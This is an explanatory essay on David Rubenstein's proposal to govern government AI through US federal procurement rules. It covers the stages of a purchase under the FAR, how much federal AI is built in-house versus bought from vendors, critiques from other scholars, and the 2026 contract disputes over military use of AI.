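# David S. Rubenstein's "Acquiring Ethical AI" and federal purchasing as a way to govern AI

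## How the federal government bought AI before 2021

In his article "Acquiring Ethical AI", the American law professor David S. Rubenstein argues that US federal purchasing rules should make agencies check artificial intelligence (AI) systems for safety, fairness, transparency and accountability before using them. He calls AI that meets such principles "ethical AI", and he calls government agencies' use of AI for tasks that officials used to do "algorithmic governance". When he wrote, the Federal Bureau of Investigation used AI in law enforcement, the Social Security Administration in deciding benefits claims, and the Department of Homeland Security in immigration.

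Rubenstein held a chair in constitutional law at Washburn University. He had earlier clerked for Sonia Sotomayor when she was an appeals court judge and spent three years as an assistant US attorney in New York. He posted a draft of *Acquiring Ethical AI* on November 18, 2020, and the *Florida Law Review* published the final version in volume 73, issue 4, dated July 1, 2021. His companion report for a policy group called the Great Democracy Initiative, *Federal Procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), came out between the two and lays out that year's purchasing rules with citations.

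### The steps of a purchase

The main rulebook is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which federal executive agencies follow when they spend money from Congress on goods and services. Statutes, presidential orders and each agency's own regulations add to it. The FAR's aims include competition, honesty, efficiency, value for money and a fair spread of contracts, and these often conflict. The rules described here are those of 2020. The government began to rewrite the FAR in 2025, so the current wording and numbering may differ.

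A purchase under the FAR begins with planning. If an agency wants software that picks out suspicious benefit claims, its staff must decide what the agency needs and how to buy it before they approach any vendor. The FAR requires them to consider some factors besides cost when planning. Separate federal law requires agencies to assess the harm that could result if someone broke into their information systems. Rubenstein pointed out in the companion report that no law then required an equivalent assessment for AI.

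Next, the agency issues a solicitation, a published request to which vendors respond. Solicitations take different forms. In a request for information, the agency asks vendors what is available and at what price, but it cannot turn their answers into a contract. In a request for proposals, it states its requirements and invites offers, which it may then negotiate. It uses a request for quotations to order from the federal supply schedules, which are standing catalogues of goods and services.

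The agency then compares the bids and chooses a winner, a step called source selection. Under the FAR, contracting officers, the officials who can sign contracts for the government, must look for the "best value", which need not be the lowest price. When an agency can define its requirements clearly and runs little risk that the vendor will fail, as when it buys office chairs, price may decide the winner. When the requirements are less clear and the risk of failure is greater, technical quality or the vendor's past performance may count for more than price. The agency in the example could therefore choose a well-tested fraud detector at $2.6 million over a poorly tested one at $2 million.

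But it could do so only if it had announced beforehand that testing would count. The FAR requires an agency to judge proposals "solely on the factors and subfactors specified in the solicitation". Within that limit officials have wide discretion, and courts reviewing an award ask only whether it was reasonable and consistent with the stated criteria. Rubenstein notes that the rules in 2020 allowed contracting officers to make fairness or explainability a criterion, but that they generally did not. If a solicitation left fairness out, the agency could not give a bidder credit for a much fairer system.

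Before any award, the contracting officer must also make a responsibility determination, a finding that the vendor is fit to receive the contract. The vendor must be able to do the job, with enough money, the necessary organization and technical skill, and a satisfactory record of performance on earlier contracts, integrity and business ethics. It must also be "otherwise qualified and eligible", a phrase that covers conditions the government attaches to serve social and economic goals that have little to do with the job. In 2020, for example, contracting officers had to reject vendors that broke the federal equal employment rules, however good their products were.

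After an agency awards a contract, the vendor performs it under the agency's supervision. In a conventional software contract, the parties fix the technical requirements at signing, which can leave the agency tied to a design that turns out not to work. The FAR already offered an alternative, modular contracting, in which a vendor delivers a system in increments that each work without the later ones. The agency can then learn from one increment before ordering the next.

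### What the government gets when it buys software

Rules on software rights matter more for AI than for most purchases. Under the FAR, a vendor selling a commercial product, meaning one sold to the general market, generally need not give the government rights to modify, reproduce or disclose the software beyond what the two sides agree. An agency that buys an AI system off the shelf may therefore get a working tool without access to the vendor's trade secrets. Even if it has access, federal law or a nondisclosure agreement may bar it from sharing what it knows with outside watchdogs or the people whose cases the system helped decide.

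*Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the Department of Homeland Security reported it could not explain the failure rates of its iris scanners because the technology was proprietary. This difficulty has outlasted the rules of 2020. A June 2026 essay on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, describes Part 12 of the FAR, which covers commercial products, as the regime for most AI that agencies buy from outside. The essay calls it structurally unfit for one of the main demands of administrative law, that an agency be able to show its decisions rest on relevant factors. A court can hardly check that if nobody in the agency knows how the vendor trained the model.

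### Purchasing rules in the service of other policies

Ethical AI would not have been the first policy goal that governments pursued through purchasing. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) note in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* that governments have long used purchasing to pursue goals such as favoring minority-owned businesses or rewarding sustainability. Rubenstein's companion report names several federal policies of this kind, which apply at different points of a purchase.

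Green building requirements apply at the planning stage, when an agency that wants to construct or renovate a building must plan for a set of "Guiding Principles" on sustainability. Equal employment requirements apply just before the award, through the responsibility determination. Vendors must also agree at that stage to an acceptable plan for subcontracting with small businesses.

Security rules go further. A defense statute for fiscal year 2019 forbids executive agencies to contract with firms that use certain telecommunications equipment from blacklisted companies, including the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The ban covers what a vendor uses as well as what it sells, so the government was already using its contracts to change how firms equip themselves. The Pentagon was also phasing in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which outside auditors certify that a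 vendor protects sensitive information adequately. Vendors without the required level of certification cannot compete for the contract.

These precedents establish that the government may use purchasing rules to pursue policy of this kind. It is harder to say whether such rules would work as well for ethical AI. An auditor can check whether a firm owns a Huawei router, but algorithmic fairness has many competing definitions. Rubenstein thought in 2020 that a certificate for ethical AI would be premature.

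### How much was bought and how much was built

All this matters only to the extent that the government buys its AI, because tools written by an agency's own staff do not go through source selection. Rubenstein wrote in 2020, in both the companion report and *Acquiring Ethical Algorithmic Governance*, a post announcing the article, that agencies would procure "many (if not most)" of their AI tools from industry. The best count available to him suggested, if anything, that most of their tools did not come from industry.

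Engstrom and colleagues, a team from Stanford and New York University, counted federal uses of AI in *Government by Algorithm*, a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. Between January and August 2019, they searched the web and other public sources for signs of machine learning, AI that learns patterns from data, at the 142 largest civilian agencies. They found 157 uses or planned uses at 64 agencies. Agency staff had built 84 (53%). Commercial contractors accounted for 33%, and non-commercial partnerships, such as work with universities or public competitions, accounted for the remaining 14%. The team remarked that scholars had fixated on private contracting.

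The 53% figure has weaknesses. The team left out the military and intelligence agencies, because reliable public information about them is hard to get. Only a third of the 157 tools were fully deployed, so the figure mixes working systems with pilots and plans. It also gives a small experiment the same weight as a system that handles millions of cases.

Senator Gary Peters told a hearing on AI purchasing in September 2023 that vendors had supplied more than half of the AI tools in federal use. *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery* (2023) gives no source for the figure, though later writers, including Johnson and colleagues, have repeated it. The CIO Council, made up of agencies' chief information officers, summarized a later government-wide inventory in *AI in Action*, which instead puts the share developed in-house at about 50%.

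All of these counts support "many", but they don't establish "most" for the federal government, and something near half fits the evidence better. Rubenstein cited the Stanford figure in a footnote, but his sentence was a forecast, based on the view that agencies wanted far more AI than their own staff could design and monitor. He could point to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, which had reported a "severe shortage of AI knowledge" in the Defense Department and other parts of government. The forecast looks sounder for cities, since five of the seven that Johnson and colleagues studied could not build their own AI.

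Engstrom and colleagues thought that AI tools built in-house tend to fit an agency's work and the law better than tools bought from vendors. Their example is Insight, a program that checks draft disability decisions at the Social Security Administration for errors. Its author, Kurt Glaze, was an attorney who had taught himself to program and moved into a programming job, and he built in the warnings he would have wanted as an adjudicator. Vendors can hire people whom the government cannot afford under its salary caps, and may produce more sophisticated tools at lower cost. But they can also have interests of their own. The company that supplied a classification tool to the Patent and Trademark Office also sold services to patent applicants, and advertised its work for the office to attract them.

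In *The Outsourcing of Algorithmic Governance*, an essay written just after the events of December 2020, Rubenstein traces agencies' reliance on vendors to the 1990s, when both parties wanted a smaller and more businesslike government. Decades of hiring caps and freezes followed, and agencies turned to contractors for work their own staff might have done. Federal spending on research and development fell over the same period. Private capital paid for most of the new technology, and the government did not get the property rights that usually come with public funding.

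### The policy of late 2020

Congress and the White House were by then paying close attention to AI. Only two bills in Congress had used the term "artificial intelligence" in 2015 and 2016, but by the end of 2019 there were 51. In November 2020 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda direct the agencies, issued guidance on how agencies should approach AI in the private sector, through regulation or other means. On December 3 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which dealt with the agencies' own use of AI.

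The order set out common principles meant to foster public trust. The first covered purchasing, telling agencies to "design, develop, acquire, and use" AI with respect for the nation's values and in line with the Constitution and other laws, including those on privacy and civil rights. An order from the last weeks of that administration also began the publication of federal AI inventories, according to FedScoop, and Congress later required them by statute. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

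Executive Order 13960 came out on the day Rubenstein finalized his companion report, so he had time only to add a footnote, where he wrote that the order was consistent in many ways with his own proposals. In the essay that followed, he welcomed the order's principles but called putting them into practice a major challenge. Private AI remained almost unregulated, so an agency buying a system could not assume that anyone had already checked it.

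### The nearest earlier work

Legal scholars had mostly studied government AI through constitutional rights and administrative law. The work closest to Rubenstein's is *Procurement as Policy* (2019), by Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger of the University of California, Berkeley. They begin by observing that whoever designs a machine-learning system makes policy. The designer decides what the system should predict, which data it should learn from, and whether it is worse to flag an innocent person or to miss a guilty one. An agency that buys the system also adopts those decisions, often without knowing what they were.

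Mulligan and Bamberger's opening example comes from Wisconsin, where courts used a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant would offend again. Eric Loomis challenged its use in his sentencing, partly because it might take gender into account. The federal government's lawyer conceded that this was "a serious constitutional question", but advised the Supreme Court against hearing the case because it was unclear how COMPAS treated gender. The Court declined the case. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had deliberated on how COMPAS should treat gender, and concluded that the state had left the decision to the vendor. They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records on six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction could supply the algorithm and the details of its development.

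Mulligan and Bamberger blame what they call a "procurement mindset". Purchasing law focuses on price, competition and fairness among bidders, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a contract in court. The public has no say, and the agency does not have to explain the policy choices built into the product. They propose treating the adoption of AI systems as policymaking under administrative law, with expert deliberation, a record of reasons, and public participation. They suggest central teams of technologists to advise agencies, assessments of a system's likely impact, and "contestable design", which makes a system's built-in value choices visible so that people can dispute them.

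Rubenstein accepted much of this diagnosis, citing the article, but disagreed with Mulligan and Bamberger about the remedy. They wanted agencies to abandon the procurement mindset, while he thought purchasing law could itself provide much of the checking.

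## The argument of 2020 and 2021 for governing AI through purchasing

Rubenstein's argument starts from his forecast that agencies short of technical staff would buy much of their AI from an almost unregulated market. He did not oppose these purchases, and thought AI might make decisions on benefits and immigration faster and more consistent. In the companion report, he cited an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that automation could save the federal government more than $500 billion over ten years. But he worried that an agency might not be able to lawfully use a product that was good enough for a private buyer.

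Federal agencies, unlike companies, must give courts reasons for their decisions and respect due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, which limits how the government may take away someone's benefits or liberty. Some of the most powerful AI systems are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through correlations too numerous for anyone to follow. The vendor may also claim its training data as a trade secret. If an agency stops someone's benefits because such a system flagged them, the agency's lawyers may be unable to explain to a court why it did.

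Like Mulligan and Bamberger, Rubenstein worried that agencies buy policy choices along with the software. Suppose an agency wants a system that predicts which applicants will be good hires. The vendor has to decide what a good hire looks like, and may train the system on employees past managers promoted and rated well. If those managers favored men, the system will too. Removing sex from the data may not help, because other details can stand in for it, as zip codes do for race. The agency will then be choosing its staff by criteria that nobody there decided on.

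A more basic defect of some products is that nobody can check what they claim to predict. Rubenstein contrasts tools that detect crime, whose results a person can verify, with tools that predict "criminality". In 2020 Harrisburg University advertised software that could supposedly tell from a face whether someone was likely to become a criminal, with 80% accuracy and no racial bias. Thousands of experts signed a letter of protest, and the publisher confirmed it had rejected the paper about the software. An agency with no duty to question such claims could still have bought the product.

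Mistakes do more harm at scale, which Rubenstein illustrates by comparing an AI system that makes 100,000 predictions, 10% of them wrong, with a person who makes 100 recommendations, 20% of them wrong. The person's errors affect 20 people. The companion report gives 1,000 for the system, but 10% of 100,000 is 10,000, so the contrast is ten times larger than he made it. However, people with a 20% error rate would get 20,000 of those 100,000 cases wrong, so the system is more accurate. The danger is that a single flaw in one product can affect thousands of people before anyone notices it, which is a good reason to look for flaws before an agency starts using the product.

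Lawsuits can also expose such flaws, but only after the harm is done. In Detroit, police relying on facial recognition arrested the wrong man at home in front of his young daughters. The officers acknowledged the mistake and the case against him collapsed, but he had already spent hours in jail. In the post announcing the article, Rubenstein argues that purchasing procedures could expose many of these flaws more efficiently and before anyone is hurt, though he gives no cost figures. His claim is most plausible for flaws that testing can reveal, and less so for those that appear only when a system is used in conditions its designers did not foresee.

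In the article's abstract, Rubenstein goes further, calling the procurement system "uniquely situated" to check government AI in ways that other legal frameworks do not. The companion report gives some support for this. Courts generally cannot review an agency's internal operations, such as how it hires staff or divides its resources, so a biased tool for those tasks may never come before a judge. A purchasing rule would cover that tool like any other the agency buys.

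### The government's own AI and the wider market

The argument so far, which is Rubenstein's main claim, concerns only the AI that the government itself uses. It doesn't depend on a new theory of how markets work. If Congress requires agencies to assess an AI system before they buy it, and officials do the assessment competently, the government will buy fewer bad systems.

He also claims that federal buying power can change what vendors sell to everyone else, an effect he considers less direct but equally important. He writes that vendors that expect questions about bias and auditing will "compete for an ethical edge", and that the government's example will encourage innovation and public trust. In *Procurement as AI Governance*, Ben Dor and Coglianese (2021) make the similar but more cautious claim that companies adapting to government standards "could" inspire better practice throughout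 the industry.

This works only if a vendor values federal sales enough to redesign its product to keep them. Advocates tend to cite the government's total spending. Polsky and Doty (2024), in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, put federal purchases at nearly $700 billion a year, but that sum covers all goods and services. A vendor deciding whether to redesign its AI will care about the government's share of AI sales, which nobody can work out from the total.

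Public buyers often seem to feel that they lack bargaining power. More than 300 federal, state and local agencies have joined the GovAI Coalition, which pools their bargaining power to put them on a more equal footing with AI vendors, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse*. Dependence on a product weakens a buyer further. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, point out that products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon that are common in federal agencies incorporate Anthropic's AI model, Claude. An agency that wanted to stop using Claude would struggle even to find everywhere it was running.

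For private customers to benefit, the vendor must also sell its improved product to everyone. If it can cheaply maintain separate versions for the government and the public, private customers gain nothing. Much depends on how Congress writes the rule. If the rule covers the product, it applies only to the version that the government buys. The Huawei ban is harder to get around because it covers the firm, so a contractor cannot comply just by offering the government a clean version. Rubenstein's suggestion that ethical AI could form part of the responsibility determination might work the same way, because contracting officers would be judging the firm.

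Vendors competing on ethics would also need an agreed way to demonstrate their advantage. Independent laboratories test many other products against clear standards before a government buys them. Tech Policy Press' *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* reports no equivalent for AI, where most standards are voluntary. The claim about the wider market is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but neither Rubenstein nor Ben Dor and Coglianese give an example of federal purchasing making an AI product safer or fairer for private customers.

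### Purchasing compared with direct regulation

The obvious alternative to purchasing rules is command-and-control regulation, in which the state sets rules for every firm in a market and punishes those that break them. A regulation on hiring software would bind a vendor whether it sold to the Army or to a supermarket. A purchasing rule binds the agency and, through the contract, a vendor that wants the agency's business. It does not cover the supermarket's software or the tools that agency staff build themselves.

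Purchasing has the advantage that the check comes before the agency commits to a system. Regulators can also require approval in advance, as they do for drugs, but they enforce many rules only after someone is caught breaking them.

Enforcement is a weak point of governing AI through purchasing. The main enforcer is the agency that wants the product, whereas a regulator can inspect and fine firms whose products it has no wish to use. If the agency's officials are careless, outsiders can seldom take them to court. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, would have an independent authority certify standards and license public bodies to adopt digital technology. Whatever people think of that authority, he argues, the answer is "clearly not procurement". He nevertheless expects purchasing to take on the role. In *'Government Cloud Procurement' as precursor of procurement gatekeeping?*,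 he observes that public contracts had already filled some of the gaps left by missing legislation on cloud computing, and he sees the same thing starting to happen with AI.

Purchasing rules are also easier to change. Congress, the White House and the agencies can each amend them, and a contracting officer can give fairness a lot of weight in one purchase and little in another. But this also makes it easy for a new president to abolish a predecessor's rules. In his 2025 article *Federalism & Algorithms*, Rubenstein notes that President Trump immediately rescinded President Biden's main AI order. Ben Dor and Coglianese describe purchasing standards as a form of "soft law", meaning norms without the force of a statute. But Rubenstein asked federal lawmakers to act, and he wanted the law to require agencies to assess AI.

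Neither kind of purchasing rule can settle whether the government should be doing something at all. Rubenstein writes that making facial recognition equally accurate for every group would not resolve the worries about power and liberty. An agency can be asked in a risk assessment whether it should watch people, but if it wants to, it will probably say yes.

### Objections and replies

In the companion report, Rubenstein anticipated the objection that federal purchasing is already so slow that technology can be out of date by the time anyone uses it. He replied that agencies already assessed the risks of information technology when they planned a purchase, so assessing AI would mostly formalize an existing practice. His answer had changed by 2022, when he wrote *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI* for The Regulatory Review. In that essay he conceded that assessments might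 slow things down, but wrote that "to some extent, however, that is the point", because officials need time to think about problems that would otherwise come up too late. He added that staff who distrust a system may ignore its results or work around them. The later answer is more convincing, because there would be little reason to require an assessment that added nothing to existing practice.

Timothy Cooke, the chief executive of ASI Government, argued in The Regulatory Review's *Procurement Officials Are Leading Federal AI Adoption* that more rules would discourage innovation by both contracting officers and entrepreneurs. He wrote that contracting officers already have the discretion to use good business judgment, but a culture of compliance often overwhelms it. He also noted that Congress lets agencies sign "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation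 (FAR) and are meant to encourage experiments with new technology. Their use was surging, mostly at the Defense Department. These agreements could weaken Rubenstein's approach. If lawmakers add duties to the FAR, agencies that find them burdensome may be able to avoid them legally by using other transaction agreements, unless Congress extends the duties to those agreements as well.

The shortage of expertise is a problem for Rubenstein's remedy too, because an agency that lacks the people to build an AI system will also lack people who can judge a vendor's answers about one. Rubenstein saw this and suggested that central teams in the White House and the General Services Administration, which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, might have to help. He also thought an agency that could not assemble a suitable team should probably not buy AI for high-risk uses.

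Rubenstein took more seriously the objection that tougher terms would drive innovative vendors away. He replied that industry also wanted trustworthy AI. Every major technology company had staff and money devoted to AI ethics, and "Awful AI does not sell", he wrote in his essay on outsourcing. He hoped that a government which demanded ethical AI might even attract talent, because several companies had recently pulled back from government work. Google had left the competition for a $10 billion defense contract in 2018, and in 2020 Amazon had suspended police use of its facial recognition for a year. These examples do little to support his argument, because the companies were worried about what the government might do with their products, and stricter questions about the products themselves would not have removed that worry.

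People who know federal purchasing have continued to worry about the effect of such rules on vendors. In 2024, Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Procure AI Systems That Respect Rights* presented several replies to Merve Hickok and Evanna Hu, who had proposed human rights requirements for government AI purchases, a plan similar in spirit to Rubenstein's. The associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University wrote that contracting officers were overworked and dwindling in number, and that a framework which added to their burdens was "doomed to fail" and would deter small and new companies. The dean complained that Hickok and Hu had dismissed such concerns without data, though the reply contains no data either. An engineering professor at Arizona State University added that more layers of process would leave government even further behind the pace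 of AI.

Rubenstein also anticipated the objection that his plan did too little. "Emphatically, I agree", he wrote. He saw purchasing as one part of a larger effort and noted that his proposals would not prevent Congress from passing other laws. His later work fits this view. In *Federalism & Algorithms*, he argues that states may regulate AI unless and until Congress does, and the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Call for State Regulation of AI* quotes him praising American federalism as "more resilient to regulatory capture and institutional failure". In 2026, according to the Center, he warned of problems with a White House framework on AI. In that framework, released on March 20, the White House asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*.

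### Reception

By July 2026, readers had downloaded Rubenstein's article 685 times from SSRN, an online archive of research papers, and viewed its abstract 4,346 times. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reached similar conclusions. Like Rubenstein's article, it complained that researchers and policymakers had overlooked what public purchasing could do.

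In 2022 The Regulatory Review ran nine essays, including one by Rubenstein, under the title *Artificial Intelligence and Procurement*. Several other contributors also saw purchasing as a way to govern AI but differed over the method. Ashley Casovan and Var Shankar of the Responsible AI Institute wanted contract requirements to depend on the level of risk, while Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez of the Future of Life Institute favored soft law standards. Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School was more skeptical, calling responsible AI "a management problem, not a purchase" and arguing that agencies need permanent programs to monitor their systems.

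### Policy by contract

Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, made a more serious criticism in 2026, after the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over limits on the military use of Claude. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, she argues that the United States had drifted into "regulation by contract", in which private deals between the government and individual vendors set the rules for military AI. She thinks purchasing law is being used to settle questions it was never designed for. A contract binds only the parties that sign it. The public has no part in writing it and may never see the full text.

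Tillipman's main example is the agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, reached with the Pentagon after a few days of negotiation. OpenAI did not disclose the type of contract. After a public backlash, the company announced new wording under which the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman doubts that this prohibits much. The word "intentionally" might exempt information about Americans that the system produces as a by-product of another task. The clause also opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which she reads as letting the government decide what those laws mean.

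If OpenAI disagreed with the government's reading, under an ordinary federal contract it would typically have to keep working and seek compensation later, perhaps years after the disputed use. Under an "other transaction" agreement, it would have only the remedies it had negotiated. The company's technical controls might stop a forbidden use in time, but Tillipman notes that under a January 2026 Pentagon strategy memo, the department is to use models free of vendor restrictions that could limit lawful military applications.

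Goodwin and Salem extend the criticism beyond the military. When an agency makes policy through rulemaking, it normally has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments. Goodwin and Salem argue that as agencies hand more of their decisions to AI, policy will come to depend on how officials choose and configure the tools, which they will do through purchasing, without public comment. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, where Goodwin is policy director, officials used an AI tool called SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of federal housing regulations. The officials presumed its recommendations were correct, and staff who disagreed had to justify themselves in writing.

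Rubenstein's plan addresses part of this. He wanted Congress to impose the duties by statute, which would put the general standards through public debate. Goodwin and Salem, citing the Huawei ban as a precedent, similarly recommend that Congress limit what the military may buy and that the agencies in charge of the FAR write the detailed rules. Rubenstein also wanted a public inventory of the government's AI that listed what each agency used and who had supplied it.

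The public would still have no say in individual purchases. Under the companion report's proposals, an official must sign the risk assessment, but the agency need not publish it or invite comments before buying. People would learn about the choices built into a hiring tool only after the agency had bought it, if at all. A public comment period, which Mulligan and Bamberger's approach implies, would help, but it would also strengthen the complaint about delay.

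Rubenstein mostly assumed that agencies would want safe and fair AI and that vendors might need pushing, an assumption that the events of 2026 also undermined. In the dispute with Anthropic, the vendor insisted on limits and the Pentagon wanted them removed. The January memo gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, using federal buying power against the vendors' own restrictions. A statute could prevent that by limiting what the department may buy, and Goodwin and Salem propose one for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A rule that lets each agency decide what counts as ethical AI would do little to protect the public from an agency that wants to use AI harmfully.

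## What Rubenstein would change at each stage of a purchase

In the article's abstract, Rubenstein proposes reforms at every step of a purchase. His companion report details most of them, and his 2022 essay for The Regulatory Review sorts them into planning, solicitation, selection and the vendor's performance of the contract. But the companion report begins by proposing a public list of the AI that the government already uses.

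### The inventory

In 2020 outsiders had no easy way to find out which agencies used which AI systems, who had supplied them, or what they were for. Rubenstein wanted Congress to require a public inventory of these systems, updated every year and managed by OMB, the GSA or another central agency. He allowed exceptions for national security. The inventory would include tools for internal work, such as hiring, and tools that agency staff had built themselves, which purchasing rules do not cover.

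For each system, the agency would name every outside partner, describe its role, and state how much the government had paid or promised it. The agency would also describe what the system could do, including foreseeable uses it did not intend, and the data used to train and test the system. It would disclose whether users could alter the model, whether anyone had tested it for bias, any known biases, and whether the people affected received notice. If the agency withheld any of this, it would have to explain why.

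An inventory could improve later purchases by letting agencies look up the biases that others had found in the same product, but it can't stop the purchases it records. Rubenstein also hoped that scientists, journalists and others would use the inventory to spot problems that agencies lacked the staff to find. Its main weakness is that it lets agencies withhold information, so an agency could write "trade secret" in most of the fields and still comply.

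### Planning

If a benefits agency wanted software to sort claims into those its staff can pay at once and those they should investigate first, Rubenstein's plan would require it to complete an AI risk assessment before buying anything. The team writing the assessment would include purchasing and technology staff, lawyers, ethicists, data specialists and people who know the benefits program. The official overseeing the purchase would sign the assessment.

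The team would first consider how much harm the tool could do. A tool that wrongly flags honest claimants could leave them without money for months, so this is a high-risk use, and Rubenstein would expect the team to examine the other issues thoroughly. The team would ask how far the agency would depend on vendors and consultants to design, check and monitor the tool, and whether the tool would use or produce sensitive personal data. The team would also have to decide where a person should review the results. Rubenstein worried about overworked staff who approve whatever a tool recommends, and about staff who distrust it.

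Rubenstein discussed transparency in the most detail. He warned that software for explaining a complex model can mislead, because simpler explanations depart further from what the model did. The team would also need to know what data the vendor used for training, and whether the agency could recover old versions of the model. If a claimant sues over a decision from March and the vendor has since updated the model, the agency may be unable to show how the tool worked in March.

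Rubenstein thought that either lacking a suitable team or relying heavily on outsiders could be reason enough for an agency not to buy a tool. He set no threshold for the assessment's other questions, so an agency could record serious problems, sign the assessment and buy the tool anyway. The signature would at least show who had accepted the risk.

San José, California, does something similar but doesn't delay every purchase. Its privacy office approves low-risk systems quickly and saves its impact assessments for high-risk ones, according to Kim and Kesari's *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026). That would answer much of the complaint about delay, as long as officials classify the systems honestly.

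### Solicitation

The agency would next turn the risks it had identified into questions for bidders, nine of which Rubenstein drafted. Vendors would have to explain how they test for discrimination, what biases and weaknesses they know of, and how they will keep the system from drifting from its purpose. They would also have to say whether they would allow independent audits, and if not, why, and how well outside engineers, trained agency staff, and laypeople such as judges could understand the system's results.

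The benefits agency might ask each vendor how often its tool flags honest claimants, and whether the rate differs between groups. In his essay on outsourcing, Rubenstein expected such answers to let agencies compare vendors' risks. If the team learned from an answer of a risk it had missed, it would update its assessment.

Comparing vendors is harder than this suggests. Johnson and colleagues interviewed city employees about buying AI and found that vendors reported results on their own private test data, so a higher score did not necessarily mean a better product. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for performance figures but could not tell whether the figures were good. She said someone needed the technical skill to say what level of error was acceptable.

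### Selection

An agency may judge bids only on the criteria it has announced, so a vendor's good answers can affect the award only if the solicitation makes them a criterion. Rubenstein wanted the law to require agencies to consider ethical AI, and he suggested two ways to do this, which could be used separately or together. Agencies could score it alongside price and technical quality, giving it more weight in some purchases than in others. They could also make it part of the responsibility determination, so that a vendor that fell short could not win however low its bid.

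Suppose two vendors with equally good products bid for the invented benefits contract. Vendor A bids $4 million and refuses outside audits, while vendor B bids $5 million and accepts them. If the solicitation does not mention audits, the agency cannot give B credit for accepting them, and A wins on price.

If audits are a scored factor, the agency may pick B as long as it can reasonably explain why audits are worth an extra $1 million. It may also pick A, especially if it gave audits little weight.

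If accepting audits is a condition of award and A refuses, B gets the contract provided it meets the other requirements. But A would know about the condition before bidding and might accept audits rather than lose the sale. The agency could then get an auditable tool for little more than $4 million. The drawback is that if A still refuses, the agency cannot choose it even if B's product turns out to be much worse.

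Michigan bought a system of this kind, MiDAS, which wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. According to Kim and Kesari, neither the MiDAS contract nor the $78 million contract for its replacement had meaningful provisions for independent audits, bias testing or algorithmic transparency. They argue that such clauses could have exposed the errors before the system harmed so many families. This is plausible, since they put its false-positive rate at 93%, and an auditor could have found the problem in a small sample. But state officials would have had to order the audit and act on it.

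In the companion report, Rubenstein wrote that agencies should disqualify any vendor that refuses audits, partly because the government may lack the expertise to check systems itself. He thought nondisclosure agreements and existing laws against trade secret theft would protect vendors well enough.

He was more careful about making vendors share the secrets themselves, and wanted agencies to demand only what they could foresee needing. His main example was adjudication, in which an agency decides individual cases and may have to explain its decisions. If a vendor's secrecy would make its tool unusable for adjudication, the agency should have to choose a competitor that will waive secrecy. If every vendor refuses, the agency should reconsider whether to use privately developed AI for the task.

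Rubenstein became more open to formal standards. In 2020 he called certification premature because fixed measures of fairness and transparency might protect established companies and stifle innovation. In his 2022 essay for The Regulatory Review, he wrote that a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, could set standards for ethical AI, and that the government could award contracts only to vendors that meet them. He was also less strict about audits, writing that vendors "could" have to accept them for a particular contract or class of purchases. Standards would help officials who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. But his earlier worry still applies, because a small firm may struggle to pay for proof that it complies.

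### Performance

Other problems arise only after the award. Rubenstein notes in the 2022 essay that an agency buying a commercial off-the-shelf product gets limited data rights, which may later prevent it from meeting its legal and practical needs. A custom system may suit the agency better, but the vendor can end up making policy while writing the software. In the benefits example, the vendor's engineers might decide how many honest claimants the agency should delay to catch one fraud. Agencies may not lawfully outsource "inherently governmental functions". Rubenstein thought this rule arguably should stop them from leaving such choices to vendors, although he called it "notoriously fuzzy and forgiving".

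This is part of the case for "agile" contracts, under which the vendor develops the software in short cycles, working closely with agency staff. Rubenstein pointed out that developers may make many of the important design choices after the award, and that an agency may not know which performance measures to specify when it signs. With an agile contract, the benefits agency could try an early version on last year's claims and have the vendor adjust it, or abandon the project before spending the whole budget. The city employees in Johnson and colleagues' study had reason to want this flexibility. Several came to regret the terms they had negotiated, but only after a system had caused harm, and one city found that its contract allowed it only five support calls.

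But agile contracts require a lot of the buyer. Rubenstein cited a 2020 guide by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which reported that some teams had trouble collaborating closely and some organizations did not trust software delivered in stages. An earlier audit had found that the immigration service was not setting outcomes for its agile software project. Rubenstein expected AI to bring these problems and others, so this proposal also depends on staff that many agencies lacked.

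### Evidence from real purchases

All four stages assume that an agency sets out to buy an AI system, but governments often acquire AI in other ways. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees involved in technology purchasing or governance in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Staff in these cities could buy cheap tools with government purchasing cards, accept free or donated ones, or join a contract that another government had negotiated. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government* reports that vendors also add AI features, without notifying staff, to software that a city already uses. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI tools bypass formal solicitation, but they base this on what the employees told them and did not count purchases.

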